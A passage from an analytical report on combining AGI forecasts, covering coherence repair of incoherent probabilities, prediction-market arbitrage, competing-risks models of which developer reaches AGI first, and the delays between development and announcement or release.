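| Chris | – | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 67.5% | 10% | 20% |

Each judge's forecasts are coherent, but the average probability of "both" is twice the average probability of q. The same kind of contradiction could arise on Metaculus, where 129 people have forecast the for-profit question and 97 the government one, so at least 32 answered only the first.

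### For-profit, government or university

The latest figures for three of MaxR's questions are 87% for a for-profit corporation, 11% for a government project and 4% for a university, which add up to 102%. The university figure is two years older than the others, so part of the excess could come from mixing dates. Earlier figures suggest that the dates aren't the main problem:

| Date read | For-profit | Government | Non-profit | University | Total |
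|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | 89% | 10% | 10% | 4% | 113% |
| Jul 2025 | 90% | 11% | 8% | – | 109% |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 89% | 11.2% | – | – | 100.2% |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 87% | 11% | – | – | 98% |

In October 2024, for-profit, government and university came to 103%, and the non-profit question brought the total to 113%.

If the categories are exclusive, the simplest repair is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared changes to the forecasts. When the only rule is that the total must be 100%, this takes the same amount from each forecast. The latest three figures total 102%, so each loses two-thirds of a point, giving 86.3%, 10.3% and 3.3%. The October 2024 figures for the same three categories would lose one point each.

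However, the categories probably overlap. MaxR also asked about a nationalised organisation, for which the forecast was 12% in December 2024, and a nationalised laboratory would presumably count as a government project too. Similarly, OpenAI was a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit in October 2024. If categories overlap, a total of 113% means that forecasters expect the first developer to fit 1.13 categories on average. The 102% total needs only a 2% chance that the developer fits two of the three. It is therefore better not to repair these figures.

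The case for a repair is stronger for Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), which lists the alternatives in one question. In July 2025, the forecasts were 76% for a for-profit group, 15% for a government, 5% each for a non-profit and the open-source community, 4% for a university and 1% for "other", which add up to 106%. Least squares subtracts one percentage point from each, which leaves "other" at zero. Dividing every figure by 1.06 instead would keep "other" at 0.9% but cut the for-profit share to 71.7%. Scaling seems more sensible for small probabilities, but only least squares has a guarantee about accuracy.

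### Repairing many forecasts at once

In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed the least-squares repair for whole panels and called it the coherent approximation principle. The repair can be too slow to calculate directly when there are many linked questions, because 30 yes-or-no events can combine in more than a billion ways.

Predd and colleagues made it faster by splitting the problem into small groups of linked questions:

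1. Put everyone's forecasts into one list. If several people answered the same question, use their average and give it more weight.
2. Group each question with the ones that constrain it, such as "A and B" with A and with B.
3. Make the smallest repair that removes the contradictions within one group, then move on to the next.
4. Repeat until the forecasts stop changing.

Repairs to one group can create contradictions in another, which is why the procedure has to go round several times. Suppose forecasts of AGI before 2028, 2029 and 2030 are 30%, 20% and 22%:

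| Step | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 30% | 20% | 22% |
| Repair 2028 and 2029 | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| Repair 2029 and 2030 | 25% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Repair 2028 and 2029 again | 24.25% | 24.25% | 23.5% |
| After many rounds | 24% | 24% | 24% |

The result satisfies the rules but implies that AGI has no chance of arriving in 2028 or 2029, which probably nobody believes. A flat stretch like this is a reason to recheck the original forecasts.

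The repair never makes the total Brier score worse, whatever the outcome. The coherent forecasts form a region with no dents or holes, and every possible outcome lies inside it. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point in the region therefore brings it closer to every possible outcome. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) prove a related result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* for every proper scoring rule, that is, every rule that rewards people for reporting what they believe.

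The guaranteed gain can be very small. Suppose exactly one of three developer types can be first, and their forecasts are 87%, 11% and 4%. Repairing these to sum to 100% lowers the sum of their squared errors by 0.00013, whichever type is first. If it's a corporation, the sum falls from 0.0306 to 0.0305. The corporation forecast of 87% gets slightly worse in that case, because the guarantee applies only to the total error.

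Predd and colleagues tested their method on five sets of forecasts by students, basketball fans and homeowners. Each person judged 34 events, and 24 of these combined two simpler events with "and" or "or". The table shows the average Brier scores:

| Subject | People | Original forecasts | Simple average | Coherent adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
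| Basketball game 1 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball game 2 | 36 | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Coherent adjustment beat the simple average by 3% to 14%. An improvement was mathematically guaranteed, so only its size is informative. There was no such guarantee for a second measure, the gap between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for those that didn't. On that measure, the method beat the original forecasts on four sets and tied on the fifth. The gains would probably be smaller for AGI, where few questions combine events in ways that confuse people.

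The same four researchers published a fuller account in 2008, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, which recommends the method for panels whose members answer only the questions they feel comfortable with.

### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

Someone whose answers contradict each other may also know less about the subject. *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty* (Wang, Kulkarni and Poor, 2009) therefore gave more coherent people more weight in the repair. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang and colleagues, 2011) applied weighted repair to nearly half a million estimates on the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. It reports that weighted repair was significantly more accurate than the unweighted version and took a similar time to run.

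Chris Karvetski and colleagues (2013) tested the idea on 58 psychology students, who each judged statements on 60 general-knowledge topics. For example, the students gave probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the third.

Suppose a student answers 60%, 30% and 70%. The least-squares repair moves each answer by 6.7 points, to 53.3%, 23.3% and 76.7%. The distance between the old and new answers, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, measures her incoherence. Here it is 0.115. One formula then gives her a weight of:

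w = e^(−β × incoherence)

A perfectly coherent student has a weight of 1, and β controls how heavily the formula penalises incoherence. The student in the example has a weight of 0.89 if β is 1, 0.32 if it is 10 and almost zero if it is 100. The formula also penalises people who answer 50% to everything because they have no idea, since their answers for the two separate events add up to 100%, not the 50% they gave for either one happening.

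*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) reports that repairing the answers and weighting them by coherence improved on a simple average by up to 30%. In the moon-landing task, however, the answers were facts that some students knew and others didn't. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so coherence may be a weaker sign of who has the better forecast.

In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed these data along with experiments on 2,858 other people. Weighting by coherence generally improved accuracy but sometimes reduced it, especially when the penalty for incoherence was heavy. Coherence on one task was of limited use for predicting accuracy on another, so a quiz about the moon landing is a poor way to choose weights for AGI forecasters. An analyst would need each person's answers to several linked AGI questions, which the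 published medians don't show. Even then, people who copied the community's forecasts would look as coherent as the community.

### Why trading leaves some contradictions

Traders on a prediction market can profit from contradictory prices, and their trades remove the contradiction. This is called arbitrage. Suppose Yes shares in "AGI before 2028" trade at 30 cents and Yes shares in "AGI before 2029" trade at 25 cents. A trader can buy Yes on "before 2029" for 25 cents and No on "before 2028" for 70 cents, a total of 95 cents. If AGI arrives before 2028, the Yes share pays $1. If it arrives in 2028, both shares pay $1. If it arrives later, the No share pays $1. She gets at least $1 in every case, and her purchases push the 2029 price up and the 2028 price down.

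Such a trade may still not be worth making. If MaxR's three questions were mutually exclusive contracts priced at 87, 11 and 4 cents, one No share in each would cost $1.98 and pay at least $2. At 4% interest, $1.98 earns two cents in about three months, but MaxR's questions are not due to resolve until the end of 2099. Any fee above two-thirds of a cent per share would also wipe out the guaranteed profit.

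Evidence from Polymarket suggests that traders are much less likely to correct contradictions when doing so locks up their money. On some questions with exclusive outcomes, the site lets traders convert No shares before the question resolves. With three outcomes, for example, a trader can immediately swap one No share in each of two outcomes for $1 plus a Yes share in the third, which is worth the same. Traders can't make the reverse swap. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, estimate that traders made $1.086 million from arbitrage by converting shares and only $32,000 by holding complete sets of shares until the question resolved. In order books from April and May 2026, contradictions that traders could exploit through conversion were also much rarer than those they couldn't exploit this way. The comparison isn't a controlled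 experiment, but it fits the idea that traders mostly ignore profits they have to wait for.

Contradictions between separate markets are harder to find. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, used a language model to check 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections. It classed 1,576 pairs as dependent, but after an automatic check and a manual one, only 13 met their definition of a link that allows arbitrage. The team estimated total arbitrage profits on Polymarket at about $40 million over a year, far more than Gebele and colleagues found, partly because the total includes cases where the Yes and No prices of a single contract didn't add up to $1. Traders also can't place all their orders at once, so the price of one share may move while they are buying the other.

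Differences between exchanges' settlement rules can make an apparently safe trade risky. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) found price gaps lasting at least half an hour between Kalshi and Polymarket on the 2024 presidential election, despite more than $1 billion of trading on each, and attributed them partly to different rules for settling a Trump win. AGI contracts are traded far less and cover much vaguer events. Suppose a Yes share on OpenAI announcing AGI within a year costs 11 cents on one exchange and 15 cents on another. Buying Yes on the first and No on the second costs 96 cents and seems certain to pay $1. But if OpenAI makes an ambiguous statement that only the second exchange accepts as an announcement, both shares are worthless.

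### When a repair does harm

Coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. A cumulative curve can be coherent even if it places every probability five years too late. Giving universities a 90% chance of developing AGI first and companies 10% is also coherent, because the probabilities add up to 100%.

A repair can make good forecasts worse if they only seem to contradict each other. IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop where six professional forecasters and five policy experts gave an average 34% chance that a US government-led project would be the first to build AIR-10, a type of advanced AI. Metaculus's figure for a government project developing AGI first is only 11%, although it covers every government. An analyst who treated AIR-10 as AGI might add the 34% to Metaculus's 87% for a for-profit corporation, get 121%, and subtract 10.5 points from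 each to bring the total down to 100%.

But the workshop's 34% applies only if AIR-10 is first developed in the United States by 2035. Even if AIR-10 and AGI were the same thing, 34% and 11% would be compatible as long as the chance of meeting that condition was no more than about 32%, since 34% of 32% is 11%. The repaired figures, 76.5% for a corporation and 23.5% for a government, would add up to 100% but wouldn't be anyone's forecast of either event.

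## Combining the arrival date with the first developer

An analyst may know the chance of AGI by a certain date and each developer's chance of being first. To calculate the chance that a particular developer builds AGI first by that date, the analyst also needs a model of how the arrival date and the first developer are related.

### The competing-risks model

Statisticians built the usual model to study causes of death. An animal may be exposed to several diseases, each of which would kill it at some age if the others were absent. The animal dies at the earliest of those ages, and the researcher sees only that age and which disease killed it.

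For AGI, developers take the place of diseases. Developer i has a date Tᵢ on which it would reach AGI if no rival's success changed its plans. AGI arrives at the earliest of these dates:

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ)

The first developer is the one whose date comes earliest.

Two probabilities are easy to confuse. Fᵢ(t) is the chance that developer i reaches AGI by date t, whether or not it is first. Gᵢ(t) is the chance that developer i reaches AGI by date t and is the first to do so, so Gᵢ(t) can't be higher than Fᵢ(t). The Gs for all developers add up to the chance that AGI has arrived by t. The Fs usually add up to more, because several developers may succeed by the same date.

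If the developers' dates are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 100% minus the chance that they all fail:

P(AGI by t) = 1 − [1 − F₁(t)] × [1 − F₂(t)] × … × [1 − Fₖ(t)]

Working out who is first requires each developer's hazard hᵢ(t), the rate at which it reaches AGI at time t if nobody has done so yet. If S(t) is the chance that nobody has reached AGI by t, then:

Gᵢ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ hᵢ(s) S(s) ds

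For each moment, the formula multiplies the chance that no one has developed AGI yet by the rate at which developer i develops it, then adds up the results.

The calculation becomes much simpler under proportional hazards, where each developer's hazard is a fixed fraction wᵢ of the total at every date. Then:

Gᵢ(t) = wᵢ × P(AGI by t)

A developer that always has half of the total hazard has a 50% chance of being first whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2047. Multiplying an arrival probability by a developer's share is sure to give the right answer at every date only if that share stays constant.

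Even if developers are independent, their hazards may not be proportional. Suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI in each year that begins without it. Developer A accounts for three-quarters of that chance in the first two years and a quarter afterwards, perhaps because a rival is building larger data centres. The chance of AGI within two years is 19%, and the chance that A develops it first in that time is 14.3%. Over ten years, A is first in 39.6% of the cases where AGI arrives. Multiplying that share by 19% gives 7.5%, about half the correct two-year figure for A.

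### From one developer to any developer

Suppose three developers each have a 20% chance of reaching AGI by some date. The chance that at least one does could be anywhere from 20% to 60%:

| How the developers' successes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| All succeed or all fail | 20% |
| Shared pace, fast or slow | 41% |
| Independent | 49% |
| No two can both succeed | 60% |

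The 41% comes from a model in which all three developers depend on the same pace of progress. Progress is equally likely to be fast, giving each developer a 38% chance of success, or slow, giving each a 2% chance, so each developer's overall chance is still 20%. At a given pace, the developers succeed or fail independently, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.62³ = 76% if progress is fast and 1 − 0.98³ = 6% if it is slow. The average of those two is 41%.

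The general formula, with q as the chance of the fast world, is:

P(AGI by t) = q × P(AGI by t | fast) + (1 − q) × P(AGI by t | slow)

In this example, learning that one developer has succeeded raises the chance for each of the others from 20% to 36%, because it means the world is almost certainly fast. This link between developers is separate from any correlation between the errors of different sources.

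If faster progress multiplies every developer's hazard by the same factor, each developer's share of the total stays the same. The shared pace then doesn't by itself make the first developer depend on the arrival date, and multiplying the two probabilities is still correct. Multiplying is wrong if faster progress favours some developers over others.

On 10 March 2026, traders on Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* put the chance of officially claiming AGI before 2027 at 12% for OpenAI, 11% each for Anthropic and xAI, and 10% for Google DeepMind. The chance that at least one of them would do so is 37% if their announcements are independent, but otherwise it could be as low as 12% or as high as 44%. The market had only ten traders, so its prices are weak evidence.

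### Multiplying a date by a share

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus gave a 25% chance of general AI by 26 March 2028. In June, Metaculus forecasters had given OpenAI a 21.6% chance of developing AGI first. Multiplying the two gives a 5.4% chance that OpenAI develops AGI first and does so by 26 March 2028.

That result assumes that the date and the winner are unrelated, that both questions mean the same thing by AGI, and that OpenAI's share had not changed since June, before it released GPT-6 Astra. The first assumption matters most. Without it, the two figures allow anything from 0 to 21.6%, by the Fréchet bounds. The table shows what different answers would mean, treating AGI as certain to arrive eventually:

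| OpenAI's share if AGI arrives by March 2028 | OpenAI's share if AGI arrives later | OpenAI first by March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 25.5% | 2.5% |
| 21.6% | 21.6% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 15.5% | 10% |
| 86.4% | 0% | 21.6% |

The first and last rows are hard to believe, since each rules OpenAI out in one of the two periods. The 40% row is reasonable for someone who thinks OpenAI leads now but its lead won't last, and it gives a probability nearly double the 5.4%. So an analyst who has only the product should report a range around it, perhaps 2.5% to 10%, and say that the range is a judgement.

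### What the first arrival can't show

Better data on first arrivals would not reveal how the developers' dates depend on one another. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved this for causes of death. Even if a researcher knew exactly how likely an animal was to die of each cause by any given age, a set of independent causes could have produced the same probabilities.

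The proof shows how to find those independent causes. In the notation for developers, the hazard to give each one is:

hᵢ*(t) = Gᵢ′(t) / S(t)

Here Gᵢ′(t) is the rate at which developer i is first at time t. The formula uses only first-arrival probabilities, so it gives an answer whether or not the developers are independent. As Tsiatis points out, when a model assumes independence, a good fit to the data does not confirm that assumption.

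He also gives an example in which two causes of death have a hidden link. For the weaker of the two links he tried, his formulas imply that the first cause acting alone would kill 63% of animals by age ten (in arbitrary units). A researcher who assumed the causes were independent would calculate 86%, even with perfect data.

The three-developer example shows why this matters. Suppose forecasters put the chance of AGI by the date at 41% and think each developer is equally likely to be first. At least three models fit:

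| Model | Each developer's own chance by the date | Any of the three | Any, if one drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 41% | 30% |
| Shared pace | 20% | 41% | 33% |
| All succeed at almost the same time | 41% | 41% | 41% |

Someone who only wants to know when AGI will arrive and who will develop it first can use any of these models. But the models give different predictions of what happens if one laboratory stops work, so an analyst can't answer that question from arrival dates and first-developer shares alone.

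Those forecasts do limit a developer's own chance of reaching AGI by a given date. It is at least the developer's chance of being first by then, and at most the chance that anyone has succeeded by then. In the example, this range is 14% to 41%. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, attribute such limits to Peterson and apply them to a machine that can fail in two ways.

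Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, showed that researchers can get around Tsiatis's result and recover the dependence under certain models if they also have data on circumstances that affect the risks. For AGI, this would require many races run under different conditions, such as different divisions of computing power between the laboratories, but the first AGI will arrive only once.

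Smaller milestones offer some indirect evidence, because the second and third developers go on to reach them too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, combines more than 50 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. By its estimates, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that scored above 155 points on 5 February 2026, and Google followed two weeks later. The gap was wider at 150 points, which OpenAI reached in August 2025, Google in November and Anthropic in February 2026.

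Such close finishes would be rare if the laboratories' dates were independent and each uncertain by several years. They are much more likely if the laboratories advance at a shared pace. However, the scores have margins of error of several points, so the exact order and gaps are unreliable. The laboratories might also be further apart at a harder milestone.

### Asking who wins if AGI arrives early

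The most direct remedy is to ask for the missing number. A question such as "If AGI arrives by 2030, who will develop it first?" gives a developer's share for early arrivals, and the rest is multiplication:

P(developer i is first by t) = P(AGI by t) × P(developer i is first, if AGI arrives by t)

This is true by definition and doesn't assume independence or proportional hazards. Forecasters could answer it for several periods, such as before 2028, 2028 to 2030, the rest of the 2030s and later. A developer's shares, weighted by the chance of AGI arriving in each period, must average to its overall share, so an analyst can also check the answers for contradictions.

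Such forecasts don't show what would cause a developer to win. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an election. If a bad economy makes a Democratic victory more likely, the economy may well be worse when Democrats win, even if their winning does it no harm. Similarly, OpenAI might have a high chance of being first if AGI arrives early because a breakthrough at OpenAI is one of the main ways that could happen. That wouldn't mean a government could help OpenAI by speeding up the whole industry.

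*Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, part of the documentation from the forecasting company FutureSearch, distinguishes the two kinds of question and recommends a separate tool when the condition is a choice the user controls. The ordinary conditional forecast is the right one for combining a date with a developer.

Conditional questions are awkward to run on markets because the operator has to refund the bets if the condition isn't met. They are also hard to learn from because if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, for example, nobody can score the forecasts of who would have developed it first.

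FRI is trying to measure how well AI systems answer conditional questions. In its earlier test, the systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand them, according to Astral Codex Ten. FRI's experts expected gradual improvement. They wouldn't guess whether current systems were better or worse than an average smart person, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters. They were preparing a new benchmark.

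They are also using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. By doing this repeatedly, they can see the range of outcomes and how the change affected it, which nobody can observe in the real world.

They also observed that a forecasting AI told to assume fast timelines raises its estimates on all AI questions without really working out what that assumption implies. The same weakness would spoil its forecast of who develops AGI first if AGI arrives early, because the forecaster has to work out which laboratories an early arrival would favour. This evidence is second-hand, and newer systems may do better. For now, it seems safer to take conditional shares from experienced human forecasters and use AI answers only as a check.

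### How the first-developer forecasts have moved

Metaculus opened its main question on the first developer on 7 August 2025. Manifold's older market offers a comparison, although it treats OpenAI and Microsoft as one option:

| Source | Date read | Alphabet | Anthropic | OpenAI | Everyone else | Forecasters or traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Apr 2025 | 20% | 16% | 31% | 33% | 51 |
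| Metaculus | 30 Oct 2025 | 32.7% | 18.0% | 23.2% | 26.1% | 58 |
| Metaculus | 21 Nov 2025 | 35.2% | 17.7% | 21.5% | 25.6% | 61 |
| Manifold | 24 Nov 2025 | 24% | 12% | 29% | 36% | 60 |
| Metaculus | 7 Jun 2026 | 33.1% | 26.4% | 21.6% | 18.9% | 78 |

Anthropic's gain on Metaculus between November and June came mostly from the smaller developers, whose combined share fell by 6.7 points. Forecasters had become more confident that one of the three leaders would be first. Seventeen more people had answered by June, and their views could account for part of the change.

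Small movements in these shares deserve little attention. Alphabet's share rose by 2.5 points in three weeks that autumn, more than it changed over the following six months. By 26 October 2026 the question had 98 forecasters, at least 20 of whom were not included in the June shares.

In November 2025 the two sites disagreed about the favourite. Manifold's market closes at the end of 2029 and Metaculus's question runs to 2075, so the difference might mean that OpenAI is more likely to be first if AGI arrives early. That would help in estimating the conditional shares, but the inference is shaky because the sites have different users, Microsoft adds something to OpenAI's total, and Manifold's market can resolve without anyone reaching AGI. The two Manifold markets that The Information found favouring Google DeepMind are also evidence against this inference.

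Few questions about which organisation will win an AI contest have resolved. One that has is Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, about a competition to solve abstract puzzles. The crowd's final forecast gave OpenAI 29%, "another organization" 28% and Google 17%, and the correct answer was "another organization". One result is weak evidence of the crowd's skill, especially when the top two options were almost tied, and a prize contest may suit small teams better than the race to AGI does. The result is still a reason to include an "other" option in any list of developers.

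### Markets on the best current model

Traders bet far more on which company currently has the best model. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists the results of Polymarket's monthly contracts, which attracted $29 million in January 2026. Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won from February to September, and Google won again in October. On 24 November, traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of winning that month.

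OpenAI never won in those 15 months, yet its models had the top score on Epoch AI's index for most of the time between August 2025 and June 2026. The contracts settle according to Arena's text leaderboard, which ranks models by users' comparisons of their answers, while Epoch's index combines benchmark scores. A company can therefore be well ahead on one measure and behind on the other, and neither tracks progress towards passing Metaculus's four tests for general AI.

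Metaculus forecasters don't seem to treat the monthly winner as the likely developer of AGI. By the June reading, Anthropic had won four months in a row, but Alphabet was still their favourite. Anthropic's share rose over the same period, though, so the forecasters may have given its success some weight.

The lead also changes too often for the current leader to be much evidence of who will develop AGI first if it is years away. Epoch found that the top model on its index changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and no later model led for 100 days. If each lead lasted seven weeks, about 30 more models would take the lead between late October 2026 and November 2030, Metaculus's median date for general AI.

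Those 17 changes overstate the turnover between companies, because Epoch counts every change in the leading model, even when the same company made both models. GPT-5 took the lead from o3-pro and lost it to GPT-5 Pro, and all three are OpenAI's. Epoch also counts any increase in the score, even one within the margin of error. A company's lead therefore usually lasts longer than a model's, but it still seems short compared with a wait of four years.

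Prices for later dates show how quickly traders' opinions can change. On 14 June 2026, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had Anthropic at 67%, Google at 15% and OpenAI at 11%. That market had a total volume of less than $12,000, so a single trader could have moved it. On 29 July, *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*, a page on the market-tracking site Orrery, showed Google at 12 cents. By 24 November, Google had the top model on Arena's text leaderboard, and one of its models was the favourite in Kalshi's December market.

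Best-model markets are most useful for estimating the first developer if AGI arrives within the next few months, because that developer would probably be a company already near the top. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, computing power, money and staff are likely to matter more than this month's ranking. This is another reason to ask for developers' shares separately by period.

The wording of these contracts also affects how an analyst can use the prices. In May 2026, Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* had Google at 77%, OpenAI at 41% and xAI at 21%. The prices can consistently total 139% because several companies can hold first place at different times in the year. Dividing them by 1.39 would not give any company's chance of being first to AGI.

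Each Kalshi contract covers a single model. A trader who holds Claude Opus 5.5 loses if another Claude model takes first place, and Kalshi may not list every model that could win. DeFi Rate therefore warns against adding up the Claude prices to estimate Anthropic's chance of winning.

### Mergers, joint projects and secret programmes

The competing-risks model assumes a fixed list of separate developers, and a merger would violate that assumption. Manifold's first-developer market handles this by awarding the win to whichever partner clearly leads the core research, even if the other supplies the money and computers. For example, if Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic's staff led the work, Anthropic would win. If neither partner clearly leads, the win goes to the one listed first among the market's options, and OpenAI and Microsoft are at the top of that list.

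In Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, the creator instead promised to divide the resolution between the merged companies. That market also listed OpenAI and Microsoft separately, at 32% and 6% in April 2025, when the first-developer market listed them together at 31%. Before combining such markets, an analyst has to group the companies the same way in each.

Adding two developers' probabilities gives only a rough estimate of a merged company's chance of developing AGI first. In June 2026, Alphabet and Anthropic had a combined 59.5% chance on Metaculus. A merged company would have that chance only if the deal left every developer's AGI date unchanged. The merged company might reach AGI sooner by pooling computers, or later because it had to reorganise two research teams.

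A government project could bring several laboratories together. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters' median date for the launch of a national AGI project on the scale of the atomic bomb or the moon landing was 19 February 2028 (Anthony, 2020, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*). But they gave only an 11% chance that a government project would develop the first AGI.

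Those forecasts are compatible if such a project starts too late or loses to a company. Differences in what counts as a government project might also explain some of the gap. Manifold's rules exclude government-funded work from that category if a private company does most of it, so a laboratory with a large state contract would still count as a company. Someone answering the Metaculus question might count the same laboratory as part of a government project. An analyst who expects a national project should model it separately, with its own start date and a list of the laboratories it would absorb.

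Secrecy causes a different problem, because the first developer to reach AGI may not be the first publicly known to have it. Manifold's market resolves to the developer that achieves AGI and is the first to reveal it publicly, so it could resolve to a later developer if an earlier one kept its AGI secret.

Forecasters do expect some delay between the first AGI coming online and the public learning of it. A Metaculus question asks how long historians will decide that delay was. On 30 October 2025, the median forecast was 1,334 hours, or about eight weeks, and the upper quartile was nearly eight months. That is about as long as a typical lead on Epoch's index, so in a close race the second developer to reach AGI could plausibly be the first to reveal it.

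Forecasting questions about past secrets are a poor guide to how common such secrets are. In April 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 5% chance that it would be public knowledge by the end of 2025 that a major AI lab believed it had AGI internally before October 2023. The market would have resolved No if a lab had believed this but kept it secret past the end of 2025. The 5% therefore combines the chance that a lab believed this with the chance that the news would come out in time, and the second chance could be small even if the first were not.

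An analyst can allow for secrecy by adding an unknown developer to the model and keeping separate shares for "first to develop" and "first to reveal". Metaculus's 10.5% for "other" in June 2026 covers both unknown developers and known companies that weren't on the list. A secret programme inside Alphabet, Anthropic or OpenAI belongs in that company's share, so secrecy there affects when the public learns of AGI more than it affects the forecast of who developed it.

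## From development to announcement and public release

A company could finish building an AGI in January, announce it in April and release it to customers in September. Outside experts might not agree that it is AGI until the following year. Two forecasts of when AGI arrives can therefore be months apart simply because one question resolves on the announcement and the other on the release.

Four events matter here: the system exists, its developer claims that it is AGI, other people accept the claim, and the public can use the system. The system has to exist before anyone can use it, but otherwise the order can vary. People might use a system for years before most experts call it AGI.

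### What each question resolves on

Most of the questions in the table have come up already. The new one is a Manifold market, *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*

| Question | System exists | Developer claims AGI | Others accept it | Public can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, AGI before a given year | Required | Not required | Judgement against a description | Not required |
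| Metaculus, both timing questions | Required | Public announcement, but not necessarily of "AGI" | Four tests | Not required |
| Kalshi, OpenAI and any company | Not required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Required | Not required | Majority of the panel | Must be on sale |
| Manifold, Hendrycks definition | Required | Not required | Score above 95% | Outside customers |
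| Manifold, first AGI accessible to everyone | Required | Official announcement | Turing test | People in at least three countries |

Metaculus requires a system to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a secret system doesn't count. Its forecasts are therefore for when AGI becomes public, which may be well after it is developed. By contrast, a company with nothing close to AGI could settle a Kalshi contract by announcing AGI.

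A Metaculus question could also resolve before most people accept that AGI exists. In April 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 76% chance that the "general AI" question was too weak, meaning that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the system that resolves it AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the figure reflects very few opinions.

The Hendrycks market uses a definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that scores a system on ten cognitive abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. A system that completely lacked one ability could score at most 90%, below the 95% threshold.

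The release date is the date when outside customers can first use a qualifying system, but evaluators must announce the system's score within six months of that date. A system released in November 2028 with a score announced the following April would count as a 2028 release in the market. If the evaluators took seven months, on a plain reading the system would not count at all.

In December 2025, the market's prices were:

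| Released before | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 12% | 19% | 30% | 44% | 60% | 70% |

The gap between these prices and those of Manifold's yearly markets on whether AGI exists can't be read as the release delay. The yearly markets' prices, 15% before 2028 and 29% before 2029, are both lower than the figures for release, which would be a contradiction under one shared definition. But the definitions differ, the readings are about five months apart, and only 11 people had traded on the release market.

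"Released" also has more than one meaning. The Hendrycks market requires only that outside customers have access, so a launch to selected companies would probably count. The market on AGI accessible to everyone is stricter, and counts a waiting list as public access only if people are admitted in the order they joined.

### Adding the delay to the development date

The simplest model of a release date has two parts:

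R = D + L

Here D is the date when the system exists, L is the release delay and R is the date when the public can use it. If the delay has nothing to do with the development date, the chance of a release by date t is:

P(R ≤ t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × H(t − s) ds

f(s) is the rate at which probability falls on development at time s, and H(u) is the chance that the delay is no longer than u. For each possible development date, the formula multiplies the chance of development then by the chance of a short enough delay, and it adds up the results. Statisticians call this a convolution. It works for the delay before an announcement as well.

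A Metaculus question by a user named uganda, *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known*, covers the delay between the first AGI's development and its becoming publicly known, as historians will eventually judge it. In an October 2024 copy with 60 forecasters, the median was 1,207 hours, or about 50 days. The quartiles were 9 and 222 days, and 16.8% of the probability lay beyond 10,000 hours (almost 14 months). The median had barely changed a year later.

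Because the delay distribution has a long tail, it is a mistake to add 50 days to every development date. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI comes online during 2028, with every day equally likely. The chance that it comes online and the public learns of it by the end of that year is 17% with a fixed 50-day lag, but 13% with the whole 2024 delay distribution, using straight lines between its points.

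The average delay is more useful than the median for moving a curve by a fixed amount. When a development date is uncertain by several years and the delay is much shorter, the median announcement date is roughly the average delay after the median development date. The Metaculus forecast gives only a minimum for the average, because its scale stops at 10,000 hours. Placing each part of the probability at the shortest delay it could represent gives a minimum of 103 days, about twice the median delay.

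Metaculus's timing questions already include this delay because they resolve on public announcement, so adding it to their dates would count it twice. To estimate the development date, an analyst would move the curve earlier. For general AI, subtracting 103 days from the October 2026 median of 8 November 2030 gives late July 2030, and a longer average delay would give an earlier date. This assumes that both questions use the same definition of AGI.

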